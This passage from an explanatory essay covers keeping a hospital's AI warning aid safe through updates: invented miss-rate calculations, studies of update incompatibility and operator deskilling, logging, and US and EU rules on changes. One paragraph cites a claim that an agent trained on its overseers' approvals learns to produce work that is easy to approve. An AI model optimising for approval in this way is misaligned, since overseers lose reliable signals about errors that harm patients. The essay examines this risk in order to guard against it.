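2. For m, use the upper limit from tests in that state, with this hospital's own staff and workload.
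3. Where nobody has tested the nurses, or they have no sign to act on, set m to 1, which means no credit.
4. Add the harm from correct advice that nurses wrongly overrule.
5. If the total is too high, change the aid, add a safeguard or restrict the use. Never raise the credit to make the total fit.

Suppose the hospital accepts one uncaught error in 10,000 cases, or 200 in two million. The original aid fails even if nurses get 30 percent credit during a long silence. With the independent alarm, it just passes, with 198 uncaught errors, even if nurses get no credit in any state.

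The sum covers only the states that someone has found, so the hospital should compare it with what happens to real patients. The FAA (2022) records a committee's similar recommendation that airlines receive the assumptions in a safety assessment and give feedback to help validate it. A ward sister who read that the assessment assumes nurses catch 95 percent of errors at night might object before any patient was harmed.

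The rule is expensive because each state needs its own trials. The extra alarm also brings false alerts that take up nurses' time. The rule deliberately undervalues the nurses wherever nobody has measured their performance, so the hospital may pay for a safeguard it does not need or wait months for an aid that was already good enough.

The greatest harm occurs when the hospital refuses an aid that would have helped. If nurses without the aid would miss a worsening patient in one case in 1,500 (another invented figure), they would miss 1,333 patients in two million cases, against 749 with the original aid. An aid can therefore fail the limit and still make the ward safer. Before refusing an aid, the hospital should measure how the ward performs without it, and should not rely on the supplier for that figure, because the supplier gains if the ward looks bad. If the ward is safer with the aid,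 the hospital can use it while working on a better safeguard, provided that a named person accepts the above-limit risk in writing.

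## Keep the approval valid as the system and its operators change

The hospital's safety case rests on tests of one version of the aid and of the nurses who worked there at the time. A year later, the supplier may have updated the aid twice, some of those nurses will have left, and the rest will have used it for a hundred shifts or more. Any of these changes can make the miss rates in the safety case wrong.

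### How a more accurate aid can make the ward less safe

Operators who use an aid for months learn where it tends to fail and check those cases more carefully. An update can reduce total errors but move some of them to cases that operators no longer check. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and she does not know to check its predictions for them.

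In the invented ward, for example, 700 of the 1,000 patients who get worse are surgical and 300 are medical. Nurses know that the old version is weak on medical patients, so they catch 75 percent of its misses among those patients but only 10 percent among surgical patients. They keep these habits after the update.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical patients the aid misses | 20 | 60 |
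| Surgical patients nobody catches | 18 | 54 |
| Medical patients the aid misses | 80 | 8 |
| Medical patients nobody catches | 20 | 2 |
| All patients the aid misses | 100 | 68 |
| All patients nobody catches | 38 | 56 |

The aid's accuracy rises from 90 to 93.2 percent, yet the number of patients nobody catches rises by almost half.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves earlier successes with a compatibility score:

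C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

The old version was right about 900 patients. The new one misses at least 40 surgical patients whom the old one caught, so C is at most 860/900, or 0.96. That score looks harmless because it counts every new error equally. To estimate the harm, the hospital has to multiply the number of new errors for each kind of patient by the nurses' miss rate for that kind.

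Bansal and colleagues also tested the effect in a game. Online workers sorted objects with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing if they declined the advice. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85 percent. Scores improved if the update introduced no new errors. Otherwise, workers scored lower than they would have with the old AI, because they had to relearn when to trust its advice. The workers saw the result of each decision immediately. Nurses often don't, so they would probably take longer to adapt.

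In a separate test on hospital records, updating a model that predicted deaths raised its score from 0.68 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but the compatibility score was only 0.40. The old model was trained on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000, a much bigger change than in most updates. Developers can make an update more compatible by adding a penalty for new errors during training. A small penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, and a large one reduced it more.

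Later work found the same problem in language models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming tasks, each updated model still failed between 17 and 40 tasks that the old model had got right. They looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify such failures, but no sign worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model, but only one of the three examples they describe showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points. The models were small by current standards, so the rates may differ for larger ones. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines similar losses when a developer replaces only the component that searches for documents.

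### Changes that operators do not hear about

Operators cannot adjust to a change they don't know about. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent. OpenAI had announced a new version but had not warned users about this change. Critics argued that the model had changed its usual answer rather than lost an ability, but a user who relied on the answer would be misled just as much in either case.

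An aid's behaviour can also change when its software stays the same. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise alerts on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but it also changes what a given rating means. The ward system may then perform worse, and its supplier might not know about the update.

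If the hospital does know, it has to choose what to show the nurses. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent in a simple computer game and judged whether each update had improved it. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people judged correctly only 42.0 percent of the time if they saw both versions replay the situation they had just corrected, but 72.7 percent of the time if they saw a situation where the two versions' scores differed most. A hospital could likewise show nurses the patient records on which the two versions of the aid differ most, although the study's participants were not experts and its game was much simpler than a ward.

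The hospital should then test what nurses do, because asking them what they believe is not enough. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that feedback can change what people say about an AI without changing how much they rely on it.

### Whether operators lose skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight suspicious growths, which was on for some days and off for others. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. The difference was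 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme during the second period, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. Busier doctors may have looked more quickly. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, less than before it arrived. A loss of skill may have outweighed the AI's help, or the patients or working conditions may have changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed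 about the same.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres.

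| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, because they were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. That would explain both results, but nobody has tested it. The two studies also counted different growths, and some of the less experienced Norwegians did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline, though the doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

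Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim about AI agents: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing the task and judging evidence, and they need both skills to catch its errors. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, careless approvals can make the agent worse too, because it learns to produce work that is easy to approve.

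The same could happen to the invented aid, because it learned when to stay silent from alerts that nurses had dismissed. If nurses start dismissing alerts out of habit and the supplier retrains the aid on those records, the next version may stay silent even longer.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that users of a search engine judge the results it returns, whereas users of an agent are asked to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people need the declining skills to use them. These arguments show why a loss of skill is plausible, but the article is a position paper and has no measurements of the same overseers over time. Much of its evidence is about related effects, such as reduced critical thinking, or comes from people's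 own reports.

The evidence justifies measuring operators' skill but does not establish that overseeing an aid erodes it. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked without the AI, not how well they caught its errors. Unaided skill still matters at the hospital, because nurses have to notice a worsening patient without help while the aid is silent. In the earlier safety calculation, nurses missed 749 of the original aid's errors in two million cases. If their catch rates fell by a fifth, from 95 to 76 percent in ordinary cases and from 30 to 24 percent in a long silence, they would miss about 995, even if the aid had not changed since its approval.

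### What to log and which signs to watch

For each patient, the hospital should log:

- the aid's version and settings, and which data it had at the time
- every alert and dismissal, and the start and end of every silence
- when a nurse checked the patient or called the doctor
- what happened to the patient, even if the aid never raised an alert.

Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will require organisations that use these systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short to measure how many errors nurses catch, because a hospital with 200 cases a day and about one error per 1,000 cases would collect only about 36 errors in that time.

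Engineers can detect a change in the aid by running the same stored patient records through it every night. If the answers differ from the previous night's, the aid or something that feeds it has changed, whether or not the supplier announced it. This test cannot detect a change in the patients or the hospital's routine. Suppose the laboratory starts delivering results later, and the share of cases in a long silence doubles from 2 to 4 percent. The aid's answers to the stored records stay the same, but uncaught errors rise from 749 to 1,448 in two million cases. The hospital therefore also has to track how often each known state occurs.

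Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching operators for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, fewer disagreements with the system and fewer requests for further information. Each sign is ambiguous. Nurses may disagree less because the aid has improved, for example. The hospital can get more direct evidence by planting errors on a simulated ward. When operators miss these errors, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that employers could use such monitoring to judge staff, who would then have a reason to work for good numbers.

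The hospital needs a rule for telling a real change from chance. Suppose nurses normally dismiss 90 percent of 400 alerts a week, or 360. If the alerts were independent, the standard deviation would be √(400 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 6. A week with more than 378 or fewer than 342 dismissals would be more than three standard deviations from normal and worth investigating. Several alerts often concern the same patient and so are not independent, so the hospital should use its own records to set wider limits.

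### Which changes need a new approval

Regulators in the United States and the European Union allow some updates without a new approval. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a plan for future changes when it approves a medical device. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its risks and benefits. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices, the plan should also describe how the manufacturer will tell users about updates. A change that follows the plan needs no new application, but it must keep the device within its intended use.

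The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

| | US planned-change approval | EU substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| What avoids a new review | Following a plan the FDA authorised | Planning the change in the first assessment, or showing that it affects neither compliance nor purpose |
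| Who is responsible | The manufacturer that holds the plan | Whoever makes the change, which may be the hospital |
| Does a loss of operator skill trigger a review? | Not by itself | Not by itself |

An organisation that substantially modifies a supplier's system takes on the supplier's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). But it is unclear which changes count as substantial. Schnurr asks whether lowering the cut-off in a hiring system through the supplier's own settings would count. The same question applies to a hospital that adjusts its alert threshold. The European Commission plans guidelines on the subject, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

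Schnurr also observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and so how much reassessment they will need later. In his hospital example, the update to the risk rating follows a declared plan, so it probably needs no new assessment, even though it may weaken the ward system.

The hospital therefore needs its own rules for when to repeat its tests.

| Change | What to repeat before relying on the aid |
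|---|---|
| A repair that changes no answer on the stored records | Nothing further |
| A new alert threshold or other setting | The display check, and the test with nurses if alerts or silences change |
| A retrained or replaced model | The search for hidden states, the display check and the test with nurses |
| An update to a system that feeds the aid | The stored-record tests with the new data, then as for a new setting if the answers change |
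| A new ward, fewer staff or many new nurses | The test with nurses |
| Nurses miss more planted errors | Training, then the test with nurses |

Each test with 30 nurses takes 30 simulated shifts, so if the supplier retrained the aid every month, the hospital would have to run 360 simulated shifts a year. Accepting only two updates a year would reduce this to 60, but patients would wait longer for improvements. Urgent safety corrections should not wait, so the hospital can install them with extra patient checks and test the nurses afterwards.

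### Practice without the aid and the power to suspend it

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without the AI but do not say how often, and no study of nurses and warning aids gives an interval. The Polish study suggests that checking once a year may be too seldom, since detection fell within about three months. Regular unaided work may also not be enough, because the doctors in that study did almost half of their examinations without the AI during those months and still found fewer adenomas.

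A reasonable starting point is for nurses on the invented ward to work one simulated shift without the aid every three months, then learn which patients they missed. The hospital should measure their unaided performance before it installs the aid, because it can't get a clean baseline afterwards. If their unaided performance holds for a year, the hospital can lengthen the interval.

Staff at several levels should be able to suspend the aid. A nurse can stop relying on it for one patient, the senior nurse on duty can suspend it for the ward, and the person who accepted responsibility for it can suspend it across the hospital. None of them should need the supplier's permission or be judged on how many alerts the ward clears. The AI Act will oblige an organisation to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health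 or safety.

Suspending the aid has its own risks, because a ward may be less safe with no aid than with a faulty one. The hospital should keep the previous approved version ready to restore, along with a staffing plan for working without either version. If nurses have already adapted to the new version, the hospital will need to tell them where the old one makes errors before restoring it.
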